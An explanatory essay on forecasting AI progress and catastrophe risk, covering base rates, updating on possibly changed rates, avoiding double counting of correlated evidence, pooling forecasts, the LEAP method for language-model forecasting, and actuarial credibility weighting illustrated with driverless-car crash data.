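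The sharpest change in rate so far is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed a measure of prediction error for 13 OpenAI models. The error had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a backlog of improvements at once. If so, the faster rate reflects a period of catching up, and it will slow once the backlog runs out. A forecaster can test this explanation by waiting to see whether it does.

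### Three ways to repair an old rate

If the forecaster concludes that the process may have changed, one option is to extend the recent trend. This did well in the 2022 tournament, but it fails when the trend changes. *METR Time Horizons* tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. Over two years, the earlier rate gives ninefold growth and the later rate gives 100-fold growth. The post predicts that growth will slow again, so extending the new trend could overestimate growth.

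The choice of which curve to extend matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves fitted almost equally well. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they moved their forecasts earlier after METR's estimate, and now expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. These forecasts concern capabilities, which have been measured over time, but no AI catastrophe has ever happened, so forecasters have no trend in catastrophes to extend.

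Forecasters can also give old data less weight. Suppose an event occurred in each of the last two years and in none of the eight before. The plain average is 20 percent a year. If each year counts for 80 percent as much as the year after it, the ten years have a total weight of about 4.5, the two events have a weight of 1.8, and the estimate rises to 40 percent. Weighting the data this way makes the estimate respond quickly to change without requiring a theory of what caused it, but it leaves the forecaster with the equivalent of less than five years of data.

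Discounting past years raises the estimated probability of an event that has never occurred. After ten years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 12, or 8 percent, for the next year. With the discount, the ten safe years count as 4.5 and the estimate rises to 15 percent. Giving the safe years less weight moves the estimate back toward the 50 percent that Laplace's rule starts from, even though nothing has shown that the danger grew. Even an endless safe record would count as only five years, so the estimate could never fall below 1 in 7, or 14 percent. A forecaster who discounts a record with no catastrophes therefore needs a prior they would be willing to defend on its own.

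The third option is to mix an old rate with a new one:

P(event) = (1 − c) × old rate + c × new rate

Here *c* is the probability that the rate has changed. Suppose a kind of harm has happened in 1 percent of years, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the yearly rate has risen to 10 percent. The forecast is 0.7 × 1 percent plus 0.3 × 10 percent, or 3.7 percent.

A new study then appears that the forecaster would have been four times as likely to see if the rate had changed as if it had not. The odds of a change rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of 63 percent, and the forecast rises to 6.7 percent. The forecast less than doubles despite the likelihood ratio of four, because the study is evidence about which rate applies, and one of the two rates is still 1 percent.

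A forecaster who thinks 6.7 percent is too low for such a striking study may want to raise it again, but both ways of doing so count the study twice.

| What the forecaster does | Probability that the rate has changed | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the mixture | 30% | 3.7% |
| Updates *c* on the study | 63% | 6.7% |
| Updates *c* on the study again | 87% | 8.9% |
| Updates *c* once, then multiplies the odds of the harm by four | 63% | 22% |

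The last result, 22 percent, is clearly a mistake, because no mixture of 1 percent and 10 percent can exceed 10 percent. The error in the 8.9 percent result is harder to catch, because 8.9 percent looks like an ordinary forecast by someone fairly sure that the rate has changed. A forecaster can also count the study twice by reading it before choosing the 30 percent chance that the rate has changed, then updating on it again. If the 30 percent already reflects the study, the right forecast is 3.7 percent.

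One advantage of the mixture over discounting is that years without the harm can bring the forecast down again. Ten such years are less likely at a rate of 10 percent a year than at 1 percent, so they would lower the probability of a change from 63 to 40 percent, and the forecast to 4.6 percent.

The weakness of this method is that the forecast depends heavily on the new rate, which can be hard to estimate. With *c* at 63 percent, a new rate of 3 percent gives a forecast of 2.3 percent, and a new rate of 30 percent gives 19 percent. A study showing that something has changed may provide very little evidence about which new rate is right, so the forecaster should try several and report the range of forecasts. We can at least start counting results under the new process for open mathematical problems, but for catastrophes the new rate has to come from another reference class or from an argument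 about causes.

### Evidence of acceleration and the risk of harm

People who say that the past no longer applies have often been wrong. The managers in Flyvbjerg's research thought their IT projects were unique, but every project the researchers checked had a precedent. The tournament's participants expected breakthroughs in climate technology that didn't arrive. In their write-up of the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar and the institute list the poor record of predictions about advanced AI among participants' reasons for expecting slow progress. But participants also pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

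This history is a good reason to start with a low *c*, such as 10 percent instead of 30, but not to leave it there. Forecasters of AI progress have lately erred by expecting too little change. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster may use these misses to choose *c*, but can't then use them again to update it.

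A stronger objection is that faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more harm. METR's figures describe how quickly models improve on well-specified tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Unless the forecaster in the worked example has a reason to think that the study is evidence about the rate of harm, the likelihood ratio for a change in that rate should be close to 1.

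Faster progress matters if the danger depends on AI reaching a certain level of ability. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave superhuman AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and put the risk of extinction after arrival at 4 percent, for a total of at most 2 percent. If evidence of acceleration raises the chance of arrival to 80 percent, the total becomes at most 3.2 percent. The 4 percent should not change unless faster progress also makes the arrival more dangerous, perhaps by leaving less time for safety research, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

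The tournament's participants answered a similar question in a survey afterward. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or 1 percent if they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. For experts, the figure rose from 2 to 6 percent under the same assumption. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore have reason to more than quadruple their forecast, but it would still be well below the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so on this evidence, having been right about AI progress does not make someone's estimate of the danger more credible.

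When a forecast breaks the path to superintelligence into stages, the forecaster can count the same acceleration at more than one stage. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether AI that improves AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster. For this to happen, better models have to supply more research labor, the labor has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce better models. Davidson reasons that the less someone believes AI labor caused the recent acceleration, the more they should conclude that progress has become easier for a given amount of effort. For example, a twofold acceleration could come entirely from extra labor, or from a factor of about 1.4 for labor and another 1.4 for easier progress. A forecaster who attributes the full factor of two to each implies a fourfold acceleration,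 twice what was observed.

Numbers calculated from METR's estimate need the same care. Cotra starts from the twofold acceleration, accounts for researchers' need for computing power, and concludes that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. This figure is larger than METR's, but it is not a second finding because it is calculated from the first. The staff's informal estimate of about twelvefold is better additional evidence because it came from asking people about their work.

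## Combining evidence and forecasts that share a source

Cotra's productivity figure was one of several responses to METR's estimate. A reader who treated each as separate evidence of faster progress would update several times on the same investigation.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a company will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has seen the company's accounts, another its bank payments, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. It means much less if all three relied on the same credit-rating report, however different their arguments look.

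Suppose a forecaster starts at 5 percent and finds five items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 32, which raises the forecast to 63 percent. This is correct only if the items are independent of one another once we know the outcome. If all five repeat one report, the ratio for the whole set is 2, and the forecast should be 9.5 percent.

### The effective number of sources

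Most evidence falls between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If there are k sources, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, then

effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If each source's error has variance v, the average of m independent sources has an error variance of v/m. The average of k sources whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two variances equal gives m = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], the number of independent sources whose average would be as precise as that of the k correlated sources.

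Five items with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.47, independent items. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is about 2^1.47, or 2.8, which raises a forecast of 5 percent to 13 percent. The table shows results for other correlations.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of five items | Combined likelihood ratio | Forecast from five items | Forecast from unlimited items |
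|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 27% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

However many sources there are, their effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts' probabilities. At a correlation of 0.6, the first five sources account for nearly all the change in the estimate, and a thousand more would move it by only about one percentage point.

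The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors. Two good thermometers agree because both track the temperature, but they are redundant only to the extent that their errors are correlated, for instance because both hang in the sun.

The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and have equal variance, so for most evidence about AI it is only a guide. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact answer for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were equivalent to 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. The formula also can't be used to decide how to weight a class average against a correlated estimate for the case itself, because it assumes equal variance and the two usually differ in accuracy.

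Choosing the correlation ρ is a bigger difficulty because forecasters of an unprecedented outcome must judge it without data, so they should try several values. In this example, the forecast based on five items stays below 30 percent if ρ is 0.2 or more.

### Benchmarks, news stories and experts

A better AI model usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Suppose a new model sets records on five tests of programming and mathematics, and a forecaster treats them as evidence that AGI will arrive soon. All five records could mislead in the same way, because the gains may be limited to tasks that computers can check automatically. It is simpler to treat the release as one piece of evidence and ask how much more probable the whole set of scores would be if AGI were near, which avoids having to choose ρ. A good score on a very different kind of task would add more evidence, because the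 model could easily have failed there while setting the five records.

News stories about one report share any errors in it. Bara tested a similar situation by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. Each memo's figures were somewhat wrong, so every estimate from the same memo shared that error. Bara combined the estimates into ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. Ranges from a single estimate did so 94 percent of the time. Treating 32 estimates from one memo as independent lowered this to 26 percent, because the range kept narrowing around the memo's error. The same assumption worked well for 16 estimates from 16 different memos, where the ranges contained the true revenue 93 percent of the time.

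When Bara allowed for the shared memo, the ranges contained the truth between 85 and 94 percent of the time. They still fell short because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. Repeatedly asking one AI system to summarize a report therefore doesn't remove all of the system's errors.

Wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Bara tried software that groups reports by how similar their text is. Changing the way the reports presented the evidence changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. No method that uses only the reports can always detect a shared source, because copied and independent reports can have identical text. A forecaster therefore has to trace each story back to its original source. Suppose two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, agree on a question that began at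 even odds. They are 70 percent likely to be right if one copied the other, and 84 percent likely if they are independent.

Experts who read each other become less independent even if none of them copies. Suppose 100 experts each average their own forecast with that of one prominent expert, who in turn averages everyone's. The prominent expert's original opinion then makes up about half of the group's average. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, calculates that if the original errors had a correlation of 0.2, the error variance of this average would be 91 percent larger than that of a simple average of the original forecasts. The variance does not increase if every expert consults the same number of others, because then no single opinion dominates. Discussion of AI risk is probably closer to the first case, since a few reports and forecasters get much of the attention.

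Unanimity is also less reassuring when experts share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 AI advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 66.

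### When counting each source once makes things worse

Counting each source once is a common remedy for double counting, but it discards information when a source's reports differ. Shao and colleagues tested this remedy on language models, using 2,976 constructed cases for which they could calculate the correct probability.

Each case had a hidden yes-or-no fact with a starting probability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Two sources issued three reports each, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The cases were divided equally among four levels of dependence between reports from the same source: 0 (independent errors), 0.3, 0.6 and 1 (reports always agreed). The prompts to the models included all of these figures.

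Each model answered every case both without special instructions and with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues then measured the squared distance between each answer and the correct probability, which equals the avoidable part of the expected Brier score. The table shows how much the instruction reduced this distance, so negative numbers mean that it made the answers worse.

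| Model | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Opus and Sol's answers were already almost perfect. Following the instruction made them discard good evidence, except when the reports were exact copies. At a dependence of 0, the loss was about a third of the Brier score that even a perfect forecaster would get.

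Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports, counting three copies from one source as nearly three independent reports. The instruction corrected this but made results worse when the reports were independent. The 2025 prompt study couldn't identify this kind of double counting because nobody knows the correct probabilities of the real events in its questions.

Luna had the opposite problem and often just repeated the starting probability. When the dependence was 0, the instruction moved Luna's answers closer to the correct ones, even though Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 cases. Whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction helps.

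Shao and colleagues also tried a note telling the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid overcounting or undercounting them. At worst, this note worsened a model's score by 0.0002. The note is a safer default for forecasters who don't know how a model handles repeated evidence, although the instruction to count once helped Haiku more when dependence was high.

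The task was much easier because Opus and Sol had exact figures for the dependence, which forecasters working with real evidence about AI don't have. In a later test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both matched it in all 998 when they had the figures.

### Other people's forecasts

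A community forecast, such as the median on a forecasting website, may not be independent evidence, because the people behind it have probably started from a similar base rate and read the same news. Suppose a forecaster starts from a base rate of 5 percent, and a public study with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the forecast to 14 percent. The community forecast has also risen from 5 to 14 percent. If the forecaster treats that rise as further evidence and triples the odds again, the forecast goes to 32 percent. But the community may have no evidence beyond the study, in which case the forecast should stay at 14 percent.

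Deferring to a community that knows more or has a better record can still be sensible. To keep deference separate from judgment, a forecaster can write down their own forecast and the evidence behind it before looking at anyone else's, then make a final forecast that takes the community into account. The final forecast is better for making decisions, but the initial one is more useful to anyone collecting independent opinions. If everyone submits a number that already defers to the community, the community forecast will partly be an average of its own earlier values. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people's predictions became more alike when they could see each other's, and notes that the group's accuracy can suffer.

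Two forecasts can be combined without repeating what they share:

combined odds = own odds × community odds ÷ odds implied by the shared information

This holds if the information that the forecaster and the community don't share is independent once we know the outcome. Suppose both say 24 percent, or odds of 6 to 19, and both started from a base rate of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19.

| What the two forecasts share | Combined odds | Combined forecast |
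|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| The base rate and a study with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| All their information | 6 to 19 | 24% |

The right answer can be anywhere from 24 to 65 percent, even though the two forecasts are identical. A forecaster who knows what the community has read can narrow that range. Without that knowledge, it is safer to assume that most of the information is shared, especially for a widely discussed question.

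### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

The table also shows when to push an average toward 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains that every expert's forecast gives some weight to the base rate. An average of their forecasts therefore counts the base rate more than once and usually stays too close to it. If the experts have different information, the pooled forecast should usually move further from the base rate.

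Lichtendahl and colleagues define the push as a move away from the base rate, but several common methods push away from 50 percent. The difference matters for rare events. For example, one such method raises the odds to a power, and a power of 2 turns the pooled forecast of 24 percent into 9 percent, although both forecasters had found reasons to go well above 5 percent.

Shared information reduces how far the average forecast should be moved away from the starting probability, and can even mean it should be moved closer. In an example by Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each has seen two past loans and applies Laplace's rule. One saw two defaults and estimates 75 percent, while the other saw one default and estimates 50 percent, so their average is 62.5 percent. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and Laplace's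 rule gives 67 percent. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. Two of the three loans then defaulted, and the rule gives 60 percent, which is closer than the average to the starting probability of 50 percent.

In banking, analysts can learn from past results how much to extremize a combined forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to more than a million loans. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past results to fit a method to, so they need a specific reason to think the experts have different information before they extremize.

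Another approach is to ask each person an extra question. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight given to a forecast applies to both the shared and the private information in it, which a reader can't separate. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reviews methods that ask people to predict the group's average as well as give their own estimate. People with private information expect others to be closer to what everyone knows. If the average estimate is higher than the average guess about others, the private information probably points upward. With f as the average estimate and g as the average guess, two of the methods are

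minimal pivot = 2f − g

neutral pivot = 3f − 2g

If people say 12 percent on average and expect others to say 10, the minimal pivot gives 14 percent and the neutral pivot gives 16. Knowledge weighting uses the same answers to give each person a separate weight, and the "surprising overshoot" method uses them to count how many people's guesses about the group were too high.

Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated things like calories, grocery prices and the winners of basketball games. The neutral pivot was more accurate than a simple average in all twelve, and was the best method in eight. None of these methods needs a record of each person's past accuracy, which is an advantage for unprecedented outcomes. But they can fail for very small probabilities. If people say 0.5 percent on average and expect others to say 1 percent, the neutral pivot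 is −0.5 percent. The theory also assumes a large group whose members can tell shared information from their own, which may be unrealistic on a subject as contested as AI risk.

Anyone pooling forecasts from AI systems can reduce the overlap by giving the systems different documents. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a model in which systems given identical documents have perfectly correlated errors, and the correlation falls as the share of common documents falls.

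### The LEAP method

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, turned several of these precautions into a procedure for language models. The name stands for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting. (The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts about AI, is also called LEAP but is unrelated.) Forecasting systems often give a language model all the evidence at once and ask for a probability. LEAP uses the model only to interpret the evidence and leaves the final calculation to ordinary code:

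1. An AI agent collects evidence published before a cutoff date.
2. LEAP sets a prior without using that evidence. If the quantity has a reliable history, such as a share price, code calculates the prior from it. Otherwise, a language model supplies one from background knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that letting the model read the evidence at this stage would count it twice.
3. The model looks at one item of evidence at a time and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. Fixed rules turn the labels into likelihoods. The model repeats this several times for each item, and LEAP reduces the item's effect if the labels disagree.
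4. The model also names the original source of each item. Code groups items with the same source and keeps one from each group.
5. Code combines the prior and the likelihoods using a version of Bayes' rule.
6. Code removes each remaining item in turn and recalculates the forecast, which shows how much that item mattered.

In one example, a model that read all the evidence at once gave Portugal a 33 percent chance of winning a rugby championship, more than any other team. LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80 percent chance. Removing the official tournament page lowered LEAP's forecast for Georgia by 36 percentage points, so a reader would know to check that page first.

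Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with the usual approach on 347 questions, using the same evidence for both. Only 157 were forecasting questions, and the rest were difficult factual questions the researchers had adapted. LEAP improved accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points for all five language models tested, and improved a combined score by 0.04 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brier scores improved for three models and were almost unchanged for the other two. When four other agent systems collected the evidence, the average Brier score improved from 0.48 to 0.32.

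They then tested the method with parts removed, on 60 of the questions and with one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Version | Combined score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.651 | 0.184 |
| All evidence in one prompt, plus LEAP's prior | 0.674 | 0.151 |
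| LEAP without its prior | 0.643 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.709 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated labeling | 0.714 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.728 | 0.088 |

The prior mattered most, since LEAP without it scored worse than a single prompt. But adding the same prior to the single prompt closed only about 30 percent of the gap with full LEAP, so judging items separately helped too.

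Grouping by source cut the calibration error from 0.158 to 0.088, although it removed only about 15 percent of the items. This is good evidence that repeated sources had been making the forecasts overconfident. When Chen and colleagues grouped items by website instead, they removed 27 percent of them. The calibration error fell a little further, but the combined score dropped to 0.719, probably because some of the discarded pages contained useful information. With only 60 questions, small differences like this could be due to chance.

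Grouping can also miss shared sources because the model identifies each item's source from that item's text alone, which may not mention the common origin.

For an AI catastrophe, the prior is the weakest part of the method. When LEAP has no reliable base rate for a question with fixed answers, it uses a neutral prior, which gives each answer equal weight. For a yes-or-no question about whether AI will cause human extinction, that would mean starting at 50 percent, so the forecaster would have to supply a prior from reference classes instead. A language model could also suggest a prior, but it has probably read much of the public debate about AI risk during training, so its prior may already reflect arguments that the agent later collects as evidence. A forecaster can reduce this overlap by updating only on evidence from after the model's training cutoff.

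## Weighting the base rate against case-specific estimates

A forecaster who knows the effective number of sources must still decide how to weight a base rate against an estimate for the particular case. Insurers have long worked on this problem. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), which guides American actuaries on it, traces the earliest recorded paper to 1914, when Albert Mowbray asked how large a payroll an insurer had to observe before it could calculate a dependable premium.

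### One driver and the average driver

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, imagine a population in which the average driver has one accident every five years, or 0.2 a year. One driver has had three accidents in the last five years, or 0.6 a year. That rate is probably too high as a forecast, because even good drivers have unlucky years. The average of 0.2 is probably too low, because people who have had many accidents tend to go on having more than others. Actuaries therefore choose a number in between:

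estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Z, the credibility weight, is the weight given to the driver's own record. The class average, called the complement of credibility, receives the remaining weight. If Z is one quarter, the forecast for this driver is 0.3 accidents a year.

Classical credibility, the older way to set Z, uses only the size of the record. A common standard gives a record full weight once it contains 1,082 claims, because the number of claims then has a 90 percent chance of falling within 5 percent of its expected value. For a smaller record, Z is the square root of the fraction of 1,082 claims it contains, so a record of 100 claims gets a weight of about 30 percent.

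This method ignores how informative the starting number is, and Feldblum gives an extreme example in *The Complement of Credibility*. A regulator sets the price of a new kind of insurance by drawing a random number, $670. After five years, a small number of claims suggests that $245 would cover the losses. If classical credibility gives those claims a weight of 40 percent, the new price is $500, and most of it still comes from the random number. A method that aimed only at accuracy would set the price at $245, because the claims are the only information anyone has. Insurers use classical credibility partly to keep prices stable. A forecaster has no such reason to stay near an old number, so the weight on a base rate should depend on how informative it is.

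### Bühlmann's formula

In 1967, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann worked out the weight that makes the estimate as accurate as possible. Suppose every case in a class has its own true rate, m, which nobody can observe directly. Across the class, the true rates have a mean of μ and a variance of a. Single observations of one case vary around its true rate with an average variance of v, so the mean of n observations has a variance of v/n. The error of the blended estimate is

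Z × (own mean − m) + (1 − Z) × (μ − m)

The luck in a case's record is unrelated to how far that case differs from its class, so the expected squared error is

Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a

Raising Z increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × a, which gives

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v / a

The constant k is the variance within cases divided by the variance between them. When a case has k observations, its own record and the class mean get equal weight.

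Suppose AI systems of some kind cause an incident in 1 percent of deployments on average, k is 50, and one system has had one incident in ten deployments. Z is 10/(10 + 50), or 1/6, so the estimate is one-sixth of 10 percent plus five-sixths of 1 percent, which is 2.5 percent. A Beta prior with the same mean and the weight of 50 imaginary trials gives (0.5 + 1)/(50 + 10), which is also 2.5 percent. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains that the two methods always agree for yes-or-no trials with a Beta prior. In other models, Bühlmann's estimate is the closest linear approximation to the Bayesian answer.

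The table shows how the estimate for a system with ten deployments depends on k.

| k | Standard deviation of true rates in the class | Z | Estimate after one incident | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 points | 50% | 5.5% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 1.4 points | 17% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| 500 | 0.4 points | 2% | 1.2% | 0.98% |

The same single incident can produce an estimate anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5 percent, depending on how much the systems in the class differ. If they are nearly identical, the class mean is a good guide to each of them and the incident is mostly bad luck. If they differ a lot, the incident is a sign that this system is one of the dangerous ones. Freitas-Groff's product class, which ranges from defective meat to car recalls, is so varied that even a short record of the product in question should outweigh the class average.

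### Choosing the complement

When a case has little data of its own, most of the estimate comes from the complement. Boor's *The Complement of Credibility* lists six qualities to look for in one. It should be accurate, unbiased, independent of the case's own data and simple to calculate, and its data should be easy to get. The actuary should also be able to explain to customers and regulators how it relates to the risk.

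Few complements have all six. Boor imagines an insurer that covers many art shops but hardly any picture-framing shops, and needs a fire rate for the framers. The art shops' rate is a reasonable start, but framers keep wood and sawdust. The actuary might therefore add 10 percent of the difference between the lumberyard and art shop rates, choosing the 10 percent by judgment. The complement then already accounts for the sawdust, so the actuary can't use it to justify another increase.

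In another of Boor's examples, an actuary needs a rate for a class of customers whose losses averaged $50 per unit of exposure in the latest year. Boor rejects the same class's three-year average, $64, as a complement because both averages include the latest year. The average for a group of three similar classes is $55, and the average for all the insurer's classes is $68. The overall average comes from more than three times as much data, but it seems to be about $15 too high for this group. Boor chooses $55, making the same trade-off between amount of data and resemblance that Venn faced with John Smith.

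The $55 isn't fully independent either, because the class being priced supplies 100 of the group's 800 units. Leaving it out changes the average only to $55.71, so this overlap is harmless. Under the actuarial standard, actuaries should consider "the extent to which subject experience is included in relevant experience", where subject experience means the case's own data and relevant experience means the data from comparable cases. If the case's own data are a material part of the comparison data, actuaries should use professional judgment to decide whether and how to use the comparison. The standard doesn't ban overlap or set a threshold for what is material.

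Overlap is easier to miss when the complement is an older estimate. Insurers often blend new claims with the current price, which may already reflect some of the same claims. A 2004 correction to Boor (1996), *The Complement of Credibility*, added that the current price is mostly independent only if it doesn't already reflect the case's own data.

Feldblum calculates how much each past year's claims contribute to an insurer's current price. If the insurer has always given the latest year's claims a weight of 60 percent and the existing price 40 percent, the current price is 60 percent last year's claims, 24 percent the claims of the year before, and so on. Suppose the insurer now gives the 60 percent weight to a three-year average of claims and still gives the current price 40 percent. The latest year gets a total weight of 20 percent, the year before gets 44 percent, and the oldest gets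 30 percent, because the two older years count in both the average and the current price. The insurer has unintentionally given the middle year more than twice the weight of the latest year.

A forecaster who blends last year's forecast with the incident record of the past three years counts the older incidents twice. It is safer to combine the old forecast only with what has happened since.

### When both estimates share an error

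Boor gives a formula for how much shared errors matter. Suppose two unbiased estimates have error variances τ₁² and τ₂², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. With the best possible weights, the error variance of the blend is

τ₁²τ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂)

and the weight on the first estimate is

Z = (τ₂² − ρτ₁τ₂) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂)

The table uses error variances of 1 and 4.

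| Correlation (ρ) | Weight on the better estimate | Weight on the weaker estimate | Error variance of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 125% | −25% | 0.88 |

If the two estimates have independent errors, adding the weaker one reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5 it adds nothing, because its error is then the better estimate's error plus some noise of its own. Above 0.5, the best weight on the weaker estimate is negative, because the gap between the two estimates then indicates which way the better one is wrong. Boor considers negative weights outside the general philosophy of credibility, and they are unreliable for AI forecasts because the correlation is a guess.

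Weights that ignore the correlation between the two estimates' errors can make a forecast worse than the better estimate alone, which here has an error variance of 1. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecaster who keeps the 80/20 split gets a variance of 1.12 but believes it is 0.8. A plain average has a variance of 1.25 even when the errors are independent.

A base rate for AI incidents and an expert's estimate for one system will share errors if both rely on the same incident database.

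### Classes inside classes

A case often belongs to a small class within a larger one, such as one developer's systems within the whole industry. Actuaries can apply the formula at each level. Suppose the industry's incident rate is 1 percent, and a developer's other systems have had four incidents in 100 deployments. If k is 100 for developers within the industry, Z is 1/2 and the developer's estimated rate is 2.5 percent. Suppose the developer's newest system has had one incident in ten deployments. If k is 50 for systems within a developer, Z is 1/6 and the system's estimated rate is 3.75 percent. The estimate was 2.5 percent when the industry rate was the complement.

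The newest system's ten deployments should stay out of the developer's 100, or they will enter at both levels. (A full calculation would give the system's own record slightly more weight, because the 2.5 percent for the developer is itself uncertain.)

Sometimes the rate from a larger class needs adjusting before it is applied to a specific case. Boor describes a method, named after the actuary Frank Harwayne, for pricing a type of work in one state with data from others. In Boor's example, the work costs an average of 3.13 per unit in two other states, but those states have higher losses overall, even after allowing for their different mix of work. Scaling each state's figure down to the first state's overall level gives 2.39. Similarly, if one AI developer has more incidents than another in every kind of use, a forecaster should adjust for that before using its rate in one kind of use to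 estimate the other's.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied these methods to an AI system with a real record, Waymo's driverless cars. The data covered 648 crashes in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles. Bühlmann's formula, adapted for cities with different mileage, gave these results:

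| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, so even for the city with the most data, the local record gets less than half the weight. Austin had by far the highest crash rate, but so few miles that its estimate is almost the same as San Francisco's.

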